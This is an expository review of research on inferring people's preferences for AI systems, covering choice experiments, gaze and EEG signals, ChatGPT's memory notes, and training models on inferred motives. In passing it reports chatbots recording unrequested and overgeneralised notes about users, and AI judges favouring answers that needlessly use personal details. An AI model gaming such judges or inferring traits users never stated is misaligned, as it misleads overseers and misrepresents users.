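In *Deconstructing Taste*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) combined Kansei-style words with pairwise choices. They showed 2,398 people pairs of car wheels and asked which better matched a style word, such as "rugged" or "elegant". From 575,520 choices, they calculated Bradley–Terry scores for 80 wheels on each of nine words, then looked for features that predicted the scores. Several kinds of split spoke made wheels look more elegant and luxurious, and darker wheels looked more rugged and sporty.

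People agreed more about which wheels look "sporty" than about which look "aerodynamic". The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would pick the highest-scoring wheel over the lowest-scoring one 97% of the time for "sporty" and 90% for "aerodynamic". Most wheels' scores are much closer together. People would pick a wheel a quarter of the way from the top over one a quarter of the way from the bottom 69% of the time for "sporty" and 60% for "aerodynamic". A designer can use these scores to see which wheels look sporty to most people, but the scores don't measure whether anyone wants a sporty wheel.

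AI models that process both images and text might make such ratings cheaper. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) had six of these models rank 4,950 plain grey objects on word pairs such as "elegant–messy". The models represent words and images as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "messy" from those for "elegant" gives a direction, and the researchers scored each object by how far it lay in that direction.

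The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.36. It was 0.44 for visible qualities such as "tall–short" and 0.14 for irrelevant ones such as "loud–quiet". The models therefore produce somewhat similar rankings of what looks elegant, but this may be because they were trained on similar data. Bux and colleagues didn't test whether people would agree with the rankings.

Modelling one person's taste takes much more of that person's time. Twenty professional designers compared AI-generated app screens for *DesignPref* (2025), in a task meant to last about 90 minutes. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people each spent two and a half to four hours on similar comparisons. Few customers would spend that long setting up an app.

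### Effects of context and order

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has a fixed utility, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, warn that such cycles can occur when people make a series of judgements, because the context changes and earlier options can act as anchors. For example, a photo that looks warm after a bluish one may look dull after an orange one.

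People may also change their goals as they discover what is possible. When a user reverses an earlier choice, optimisation software usually treats the reversal as random error, so it can't distinguish carelessness from a taste that developed during the search.

The format of the question matters too. Ou and colleagues had 360 people improve either text summaries or the colours of photos by giving repeated feedback in one of six formats. People who rated one result at a time went through more rounds than those who chose between two. In the summary task, people who had to rank several options without ties said they didn't know more often than those who could mark options as equal. Without an "I don't know" box, the ranking would have recorded preferences that some of them didn't have.

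Ou and colleagues recommend letting people rank several options, mark ties and show how far apart the options are. In the photo task, this format led to higher scores than the other five formats, but its advantage was less consistent for summaries. Designers can also shuffle the options and repeat some pairs in reverse order to check whether people make the same choices.

### Can people recognise what they cannot describe?

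Designers who show people samples rely on them to recognise preferences they cannot describe. These designers often have in mind cases like a secretary who remembers her morning routine with the help of the office around her, but remembering a routine is different from recognising something she likes. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, earlier choices predicted later ones only slightly better than written instructions did.

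Hong and colleagues' wheel study indirectly tested how well people can describe their criteria. After choosing, participants listed the visual features they had used. The researchers had an AI model write a caption for each wheel and measured how closely the caption matched these lists. If people had described their criteria well, the wheels with the closest matches should have scored highest. Across all nine words, the match explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. It explained 8–16% for "futuristic", "sporty" and "dynamic", but for "classic" the wheels with the closest matches tended to score lower.

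People may have been choosing by features they couldn't name. But the captions could have missed important details, and the researchers averaged over everyone's lists instead of comparing each person's list with that person's choices. Morris and colleagues made that comparison for homes and films. They found that people described their priorities fairly accurately when given a list of attributes, so some people who can't describe their taste may only need the vocabulary.

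Asking people to choose between descriptions is quicker than showing them samples, but it measures only stated preferences. In *Choice Vectors*, Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set a chatbot's style by asking users to choose between statements in about ten pairs. One pair contrasts accepting sarcastic humour in almost any context with preferring sincere language. A user who picks sincere language might still enjoy the sarcastic answer on seeing both.

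A direct test would have people both describe what they want and choose from samples, then check which better predicts what they are happy with weeks later. The poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues was similar, and it found that people were happier with their choice if they hadn't analysed their reasons first. But the experimenters had already picked the posters. A designer also has to decide which samples to show, because people can't recognise a preference for an option they never see.

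## What can gaze, hesitation and brain signals tell an AI system?

Asking people to choose between samples takes up their time, and few chatbot users rate the answers they get. But every user looks at some parts of the screen longer than others and takes a measurable time to decide. Researchers have tried to use gaze, decision time and brain activity as implicit feedback. They usually record one of these signals while people give a verdict, then train a model to predict the verdict from the signal. If the model predicts better than chance, the signal is related to preference, though perhaps only weakly, since a reader can linger on a paragraph because it is good, confusing or long.

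### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues' text-only models picked a reader's favourite answer about 55% of the time. The researchers wanted to know how much data on mouse and eye movements would help. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Each worker picked a Wikipedia topic, asked chatbots at least three questions about it, and either rated single answers or compared two side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

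From these recordings, the researchers calculated how far through each answer the person had read, how long they had spent on it, and roughly where in the text they were at each stage. Using these measures and the lengths of the question and answers, they trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which of two answers the person preferred. They split the 695 side-by-side comparisons into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four.

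The researchers also used the predictions to train eight small language models. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each model's answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| What the training preferences came from | Accuracy of prediction | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
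| Workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

The 64% figure is probably too high, because the test comparisons helped to choose the features. Chang and colleagues trained a random forest on all the data, kept the 50 features it weighted most heavily, and then split the data for testing. When they kept every feature, accuracy was 60.7%, which is a fairer estimate of what mouse and gaze add.

The largest gain in score was only 0.35 on a scale of 1 to 10, and it came from the predictor that used mouse data alone, which wasn't the most accurate. More surprisingly, training on its predictions produced better models than training on the workers' actual choices. The researchers think this is because each prediction, unlike a choice, came with a confidence level, so their training method could give more weight to the confident ones. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the training method. In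 a check with human judges, which covered one language model and 30 questions, people scored its answers higher after training in 37% of cases and lower in 15%. That check used the predictor with both mouse and gaze data, so it doesn't confirm the 0.35 gain.

Scrolling partly explains why mouse tracking worked. The pointer barely followed workers' eyes when answers were short but followed them closely when answers were longer, because workers had to move it into the text box to scroll. The pointer's position therefore reflected how far they had read, and they tended to read further in answers they liked. A website that fitted the whole answer on the screen might lose much of this signal.

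Reading further is also a weak predictor of how much someone likes an answer. When workers rated single answers from 1 to 5, the features explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings. This may be partly because workers rarely changed their score within a session.

Workers knew they would have to judge the two answers before they could ask their next question, so they had a reason to compare them and go back to the one they favoured. Someone who only wants to know how to descale a kettle might stop reading a perfect answer after one line.

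It is also unclear whether the predictor would work on new people. 27 people did 80% of the tasks, and Chang and colleagues split the data by comparison rather than by person, so the same person's reading habits could appear in both the training and test data. Giving the model the identities of the five most active workers did not improve its predictions, which is mildly reassuring.

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 30 people as they each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images. Their model predicted the choices of people it had not trained on with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did not use the last place each person looked, which on its own predicted 76% of choices. In the final second, people's eyes moved towards the image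 they were about to pick, and by the time they pressed the key they were looking at it about 80% of the time. This pattern is reliable, but a designer can learn little from it beyond what the key press already records.

Earlier in the decision, people looked only slightly longer at the image they chose (an average of 2.30 seconds) than at the other (2.13 seconds), and which image they looked at first did not predict their choice. Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite evidence that looking at something can make people like it more. If so, a bright border around one image could make people look at it longer and be more likely to choose it, and a system that treated looking time as a sign of preference would be measuring the effect of its own layout.

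### Response times and the drift-diffusion model

An online shop learns little from the products a customer skips, because customers skip nearly everything. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) uses this example to argue for recording how long people take to decide. A customer who skips a product at once probably wants it less than one who hesitates before skipping it.

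Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between A and B keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at zero and wobbles at random, but on average it drifts towards the option they prefer. If it reaches an upper barrier, *a*, they choose A. If it reaches the lower barrier, −*a*, they choose B. The speed of the drift, *v*, is the difference in utility between the options, so a strong preference leads to a quick decision. A higher barrier represents more caution, because the person needs more evidence before deciding.

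If the random wobble has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the model predicts:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with 2av as the difference in utility. In the second, tanh(av) is also the mean choice, if each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time therefore cancels it out:

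mean choice / mean time = v / a

Suppose two people both have a barrier of 1 and prefer A, one with v = 2 and the other with v = 4. The first will choose A 98.2% of the time and the second 99.97%, so a shop would need to see many choices to tell them apart. But their mean decision times are about 0.48 and 0.25, so the second person decides almost twice as fast. Dividing the first person's mean choice, 0.964, by their mean time, 0.482, gives 2, and the same calculation for the second gives 4.

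The calculation needs averages, and a single slow answer is ambiguous. Someone with no preference (v = 0) and a barrier of 1 takes 1 unit of time on average. Someone with a clear preference (v = 2) who is more cautious about answering, with a barrier of 2, also takes about 1 unit. The Implicit Association Test avoids this problem by comparing people only with themselves.

Li and colleagues fitted the model to three sets of real choices and response times, then simulated a system trying to find each person's favourite option. The system made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong, because that is when choices alone provide the least information. However, the simulated people decided in the way the model describes, so the result shows how much response times could help if the model is right. Real people may be distracted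 or bored, and Li and colleagues warn that attention varies among people doing paid online tasks.

Response times may also help when a company pools judgements from anonymous people, as it does when training a reward model. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer answer A (v = 1) and 30% strongly prefer answer B (v = −4), all with a barrier of 1. Raters will choose A about 62% of the time, even though the average preference, 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, favours B. This can't be seen from the choices alone, but the people who strongly prefer B decide about three times as fast as the others.

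Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can recover a group's average preference, even if each person makes only one choice. Their main proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier, meaning they are equally cautious. They also treat the average as the right target, so a few people with strong feelings can outweigh a majority with mild ones, and a company might reasonably prefer to go by the majority.

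The method has not yet been shown to work on chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on people's choices between rewards at different times, and they note that the standard datasets for training chatbots don't record response times. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used a dataset that does, with judgements of chatbot answers from 227 people. They compared times only within the same person's judgements, to cancel out differences in speed between people, but response time was still not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. Agreement between the four people who judged each pair was a better sign, and using it improved a reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points.

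The people in that dataset also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices, which may have made any hesitation hard to detect. Another problem is that Li and colleagues' model allows a fixed time for taking in the options, which is plausible for simple products but not for chatbot answers of different lengths. A person may take longer over a pair because one answer has 600 words.

Eye movements may be a better measure of hesitation than response time. In the study of AI images, Papadopoulos and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each choice. Response time identified the high-confidence choices with 58% accuracy, hardly better than the 55% from always guessing the more common answer. The number of times people looked back and forth between the images identified them with 66% accuracy. People also looked back and forth more often per second when they were unsure,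 so the result isn't only due to their taking longer.

### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure small voltage changes produced by the brain. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* lists portability, speed and a relatively low price as its advantages. The systems in this section are passive. *Passive brain-computer interfaces* (Ronca, Longo and colleagues, 2026) defines passive systems as those that use brain activity that occurs anyway, rather than signals a person produces on purpose to control something.

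Much of this work relies on the error-related potential, a pattern in the EEG that appears when someone notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. People produce it without trying. To detect it, researchers show someone many correct and incorrect events, take the stretch of EEG that follows each one, and train a model called a decoder to tell responses to correct events from responses to incorrect ones.

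In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. For each stretch of EEG, a decoder estimated the probability that the person had noticed an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 minus that probability. It also received rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm trained with only the task rewards and penalties never succeeded, while one trained with detailed rewards written by engineers succeeded in 54%.

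The decoder was right 70–90% of the time for most of the 12 people in the dataset, which is well above chance. Kim and colleagues trained it on 11 people and tested it on the twelfth, so it seems to work on people it wasn't trained on. A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), gave each of 12 people their own decoder. Nearly everyone's brain signals sped up the reinforcement learning, including those of people whose decoders were only moderately accurate.

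Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm by replaying EEG from an older experiment, in which 12 people watched a different robot. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so the recordings can't contain anyone's opinion of how it moved. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from an error signal as noisy as a real one, but not that this robot learned what the 12 people preferred.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to record people's reactions to an AI system's output. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated images with the descriptions used to produce them, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best decoder identified the answer with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to avoid picking up the brain's preparations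 for moving a finger.

Zhang and colleagues then connected the decoder to several image generators. If the decoder classified the user as unsatisfied, an AI model criticised the image, rewrote the description and produced a new image, up to five times. Users were satisfied with 65% of the first images from GPT-4o and 92% of the final ones. However, the researchers compared the final images only with the first ones. The AI model found the faults without using the EEG, which only determined whether there was another round, so five rounds of rewriting might have improved the images just as much without the EEG.

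A decoder with 80% accuracy would mostly accept images the user doesn't like if good images were rare. Users liked only about 3% of the first images from Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator. Out of 1,000 such images, a decoder that was right 80% of the time about both good and bad ones would accept about 26 of the 33 good images and about 193 of the 967 bad ones. Nearly nine in ten of the images it accepted would be bad.

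Conversation is harder to decode because it has no single moment at which the person reacts. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study with four men, two for workload and two for agreement. The researchers trained the workload decoders on EEG from people who alternated between subtracting numbers and relaxing. To train the agreement decoders, they used EEG recorded while the men watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target.

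In these training tasks, the workload decoders were right 67.8% and 81.0% of the time, and the agreement decoders 67.4% and 64.1%. Guessing would rarely have exceeded 54.1% and 56.2% respectively. The researchers then applied the decoders to conversations with an AI system. As a spelling contest got harder, the workload signal rose clearly for one man, but the trend for the other was too weak to rule out chance. The agreement decoder's output rose and fell throughout the conversation, with no clear response when the AI system ended a sentence with an unexpected word, such as saying that someone eating soup could taste the "mold". This may be because disliking a cursor's direction is a different reaction from being surprised by a word.

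### Telling preference apart from attention and effort

Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, ran an experiment that distinguishes a strong reaction from a favourable one. They recorded EEG from 13 people who read statements one word at a time, where the last word determined the statement's meaning. For example, a statement about women in Iran might end by calling for their independence or for their imprisonment. The researchers had chosen participants with similar views on such issues, so they knew roughly which statements the participants would agree with.

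The decoders distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy, and factual errors from correct statements with 66% accuracy. They could not detect whether the person agreed or disagreed with a moral statement. A chatbot that used the first decoder to measure approval could have misread outrage as enthusiasm, because the decoder would have shown only that the user cared about an issue.

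The other signals have similar problems. Looking back and forth between two images is associated with uncertainty, which could mean the person likes both or dislikes both. Mouse data show how far someone scrolled. An error-related potential is closer to a judgement, but it depends on what the person expected. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, many of which tested whether the generator could count objects or spell words. A participant who pressed "unsatisfied" may have noticed six ice cubes instead of seven without caring how many there were.

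Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying one while holding the other constant, as Gherman and Zander did with agreement. For mouse and gaze data, they could pair a clear answer with a confusing one of the same length and check whether rereading leads the predictor to overestimate how much people like the confusing one. They could also record people using a chatbot for their own purposes and ask only afterwards which answers they found useful.

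Individual differences are a further obstacle, especially for brain signals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder's performance is still limited unless they calibrate it for each person. Their participants wore electrode caps for about an hour and a half and had to rate every image. Users who had to do the same would save little effort. People with severe speech or movement impairments, whom Zhang and colleagues hope to help, might still find it worthwhile, although all ten participants were healthy. The researchers also call for informed consent and safeguards against decoding private mental states. Those safeguards would depend partly on how the law protects neural data.

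Better sensors would not remove another limit of these methods. Chang, Papadopoulos, Zhang and their colleagues all trained their models on people's conscious judgments, so the models learned to guess what someone would say if asked. Zhang and colleagues also asked for each rating twice and discarded the trials where the two answers differed, which removed the cases where people were least sure what they wanted. To show that a signal reveals a subconscious preference, researchers would need cases where it contradicts what people say and better predicts what they are happy with later.

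## What can a chatbot infer from conversation?

A chatbot can learn about its users without cameras or electrodes because people tell it about their work, health and plans. It can draw on the current request, past chats, stored notes about the user, and the user's edits to its drafts. All of these can suggest a preference the user hasn't stated, but users rarely get a chance to say whether the chatbot has inferred it correctly.

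### From a request to a recorded taste

Everything in the text a language model receives affects which words it is likely to write next. If a user mentions living near San Francisco and then asks about restaurants, the answer will probably list local ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, uses the San Francisco remark as an example of an implicit preference. The user presumably knows they want to eat nearby, so this preference is unstated rather than subconscious.

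A remark from last month can affect a chatbot's answer only if software adds it to the new request. The software can search old chats for relevant passages or add short notes it has stored about the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: extracting a fact or preference from past conversations, deciding whether it matters to the new request, and using it to improve the answer.

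The extraction step can record a request as a preference. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for "bands like Nirvana". ChatGPT stored the note "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend.

The strength of this guess depends on how much more often fans make the request than other people do. Suppose that 20% of users like Nirvana, and that fans are ten times as likely as others to ask for similar bands. Before the request, the odds that the user is a fan are 1 to 4. The request multiplies those odds by ten, giving 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%. A second, unrelated request of the same kind would raise it to about 96%, but a second request for the same friend's playlist would add almost nothing. The stored note leaves out this uncertainty, so in later chats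 the model receives only the statement that the user likes Nirvana.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 notes about 65 of these users. The researchers searched the message before each note for words such as "remember" or "save" and found an explicit request in only 4% of cases, so ChatGPT had created the rest without one.

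Later studies found similar results in other countries. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched data from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for trigger words in several languages, allowing for typing errors, and put the unrequested share at over 95%. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used an AI model to label 12,112 notes and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. The two datasets probably overlap, since both come from about 1,200 donors in some of the same countries.

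According to Dash and colleagues, 28% of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, such as names and job details, and 7% contained especially protected data, most often about health. These shares are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o to label the notes, and it agreed with their own labels only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

They also found psychological information in 52% of the notes. One note recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions. But nearly three-quarters of the psychological notes recorded a "desire", which the researchers define to include any preference, wish or goal. A note that someone wants shorter answers could count, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT had uncovered hidden motives in half its notes. Garimella found that about 65% of notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project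 or a working style.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said. They measured this by checking how many of a note's words appeared in the user's chat history, which included earlier notes. When they compared each note only with the message that prompted it, the overlap fell to 47%. Shared words, such as "Nirvana" in both the request and the note, also don't show that a note is true.

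A better measure is GPT-4o's judgement of whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77% of notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported (including the Nirvana note) and 4% as unsupported. Some of the "unsupported" notes may have been accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given.

To study how these errors arise, Zhang, Liu and August used an open model, Llama 3.3, to extract facts and preferences from conversations, then asked people to check the results. The checkers doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the results when the conversations came from real people instead of a simulation. In more than half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by inferring that someone "is learning French" because they had asked for one translation. In another case, it credited the user with five years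 of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

Many of these errors seem fixable. In a small test, when a second model flagged poorly supported statements and sent them back for revision, the share of statements that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. However, these people were judging strangers' conversations, so they could tell whether the evidence supported a statement but not whether it was true.

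Overgeneralising matters more when the subject is health. Zaman and Hoque conclude that ChatGPT's memory tends to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. A user who mentions forgetting names during a stressful week might, months later, get answers meant for someone with a memory problem. Dash and colleagues built a tool that warns users about such inferences before they send a message.

### How ChatGPT's memory has changed

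The notes in these studies come from the "saved memories" system that OpenAI launched in 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats. In June 2026, it began rolling out a more capable version that builds a broader summary of the user and updates it, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now calls the older notes "legacy" memories, though some users can switch back to them.

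The 96% figure therefore describes an older system. An equivalent figure for the new system would mean little, because that system doesn't wait for requests. The other percentages might be higher or lower under the new system. Drawing on many chats could correct the Nirvana error if the user never mentions rock music again, or strengthen it if the same playlist comes up three times.

The new system may also be harder to check. Dash and colleagues could trace each note to the message that prompted it, but a summary built from hundreds of chats may have no single source. Users can read and correct the summary, and ChatGPT may list sources below an answer. But OpenAI says the summary can omit details and that the listed sources may not include everything that shaped a response.

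OpenAI reports that the new system is better at recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up to date. In its example of a trip to Singapore, ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats that the user prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar, and it ranks the city's busy hawker centres (food markets with shared seating) last. This may suit the user, or it may steer them away from a meal they would have loved. Testing whether ChatGPT applies a remembered preference can't show which is true.

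### Training a model to look for hidden motives

Some researchers want chatbots to go further and infer the motive behind a preference. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* includes scoring instructions that reward finding a hidden motivation. In its example, a user says, "I don't feel comfortable sharing my real-time location", and asks how to keep their family updated. A chatbot might suggest an app that sends the family a map pin when the user arrives. This respects the literal request, but the pins could add up to a record of where the user goes. The researchers think the user's deeper wish is for privacy and control over what others know.

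To train a model to reason this way, the researchers built DeepPref, a set of 3,000 scenarios, each with a stated preference and a question. They prompted a language model to play five experts: a sociologist, a psychologist, a pragmatist, a teacher and a contrarian. Each expert suggested what the user might really want. For the location request, the psychologist might suggest that the user wants to decide what their family knows, and the pragmatist that they want something quick. Further prompts extended each idea step by step, and the software dropped the weaker lines of reasoning.

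Another language model then writes a critique of each step and gives the step a score from −1 to 1. The researchers train a reward model on these critiques and scores so that it criticises and scores each step of the reasoning, not just the whole answer.

The researchers then train the chatbot itself, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B. It first learns to imitate the highest-scoring lines of reasoning. After that, it writes five responses to each question, and the reward model scores their steps. The training software compares each step with the steps at the same point in the other responses:

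advantage = (step's score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the five scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.13. The best step has an advantage of about 1.6 and the worst about −1.6. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce steps like the best one and less likely to produce steps like the worst. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded the results on 300 test scenarios.

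| Method | Followed the stated preference | Showed deeper understanding | Risked misleading the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.0% | 6.7% | 76.0% |
| No training, but prompted to reason first | 59.7% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers | 83.3% | 75.0% | 34.7% |
| Full method | 84.7% | 76.3% | 32.3% |

The large rise from 23.0% to 84.7% was in how often the chatbot followed a preference already stated in the prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of it. The full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.4 percentage points, or four answers out of 300, and its lead on deeper understanding was also four answers. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

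People also rated the methods on a separate set of longer conversations. On a scale of 1 to 5, the full method averaged 3.92, and the next best, which learns from ranked answers, averaged 3.86. The average for each of the ten turns is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests five ratings per turn. The gap would then be three points in total across 50 ratings. The model that was only prompted to reason first averaged 3.72, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning at 3.68, although the AI marker had scored it far below fine-tuning on the other test.

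### When language models write the answer key

In DeepPref, language models suggested the hidden motives, scored them and graded the final answers. The location-sharing user was fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the guess was right. A real person who said the same thing might want privacy, or they might be worried about their phone's battery and happy to send a location pin when they arrive.

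The researchers reviewed 300 of the AI marker's decisions and agreed with 96% of them. This suggests that the marker applied its instructions much as a person would, but it can't establish what a user wants, because neither the marker nor the researchers were the user.

The scoring instructions may even discourage accuracy. They favour "creative, plausible, and non-obvious" inferences and cap safe, obvious ones at 0.69. In one published example, a family wants countryside activities that don't involve animals because of allergies. The model infers that the family also wants tranquillity, predictability and "restorative, bonding moments", and most of these ideas score above 0.8. Two of the suggested answers include birdwatching, and both also score above 0.8. A simpler inference, that the family wants to avoid an allergic reaction, would have been more useful.

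One advantage of invented users is that researchers can decide in advance what each one prefers. *HorizonBench* (2026) uses this to test whether models notice when a preference changes after an event in the user's life. In one comparison, adding a sentence that stated the change raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 24 points and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 16. So even recent models do much better when someone tells them about a change than when they have to infer it.

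An invented user's preferences change however the researchers specify, but a real person might have a baby and still prefer loud restaurants. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) had human testers answer 200 questions about its model-written conversations. This check shows that a reader can infer the invented users' preferences, but not that real users leave similar clues.

### Learning from posts and edits

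Using text that people wrote for their own reasons avoids part of this problem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with text such as a book review or a forum post. A language model writes a question that the text could answer, and the chatbot writes several answers to it. A reward model scores these answers using the original text as a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

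With 60,000 texts, this method produced a chatbot whose answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 35.9% of the time, after an adjustment for length. The same training procedure with a standard set of questions reached 26.6%. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so the result shows an improvement only by one model's ratings. A book review also reflects what its writer thought worth saying, which may not be what a particular reader wants to know. The method can improve a chatbot in general, but it doesn't reveal anything about the individual user.

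A user's edits can reveal personal preferences. Someone who can't describe their writing style may still change a chatbot's draft until it sounds right. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) measures the size of these changes by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the user's version. Counting by word, changing "Dear Sir or Madam" to "Hi" takes one replacement and three deletions, for a total of four. If the assistant learns the user's preferences, the total should fall over time.

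However, the "user" in that study was GPT-4, which edited according to preferences the researchers gave it. A real user might correct a wrong date, which reveals nothing about taste, leave a clumsy sentence alone because they are in a hurry, or shorten an email because of who will read it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways to learn from edits, such as copying the edited version or treating it as preferable to the draft. It found that no single approach was always best, and that a combination worked best in the two areas it tested.

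### Asking the users themselves

The most direct check is to ask users to judge answers to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, along with a profile drawn from their chats and notes on recent events. A model answered each question twice, once with nine relevant memories and once with none, and the person chose between the answers. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time, preferred the one without 41.9% of the time, and saw little difference in the remaining cases.

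When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, people preferred the answer without memories by 49.3% to 34.6%. With the ordinary instructions, people tended to prefer answers with memories from Claude Opus 5 but answers without them from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers picked questions where the memories changed the answer substantially, so the figures don't measure how often memory helps in everyday use.

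AI judges overestimated the appeal of personal details. In comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and a standard reward model 81%. GPT-5.2 matched people's choices in about 58% of cases, hardly better than the 55% it would have matched by always choosing the answer without memories. This is a serious problem for benchmarks that rely on AI judges, because a chatbot could score well by needlessly mentioning what it knows about a user.

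A model trained on these people's choices did better, correctly predicting 73% of the clear preferences of people outside its training data. Its predictions depended most on extra headings and greater length, but also on whether the memories were relevant and the assumptions justified. There may be little room for improvement, because when ten participants repeated some of the comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time, or 74% where they had first called one answer much better.

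*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that lets users check its inferences about them as well as its answers. It reads papers that a user selects and writes a profile of the user's interests and opinions, which the user can edit. The system did well in tests with simulated users and AI judges. In interviews, 21 real users were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but they identified nine kinds of error that the AI judges had missed, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise. AI judges asked to predict these users' satisfaction never did better than always guessing the most common rating.

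In an earlier trial of the same system, one person said that the profile "captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed". This person confirmed an unstated preference, but it wasn't subconscious because they already had it in mind. Confirmation is less reliable for preferences that people haven't noticed. Participants in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they had never made, so users might accept any profile that sounds plausible. Researchers could test for this by mixing statements from a user's profile with statements inferred about someone else, and checking whether the user can tell them apart.

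## Can behaviour alone show what someone wants?

A host who sees a party guest eating potato chips can't tell from that alone whether to refill the bowl. A guest who loves chips may eat the same amount as one who can't resist them. The guest's behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and the host sees only the combined result.

Better sensors or longer chat histories would give the host more behaviour to look at, but someone would still have to decide which of the guest's actions express a preference and which are mistakes.

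### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns by trial and error to earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what a person did and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use, in which researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on these estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

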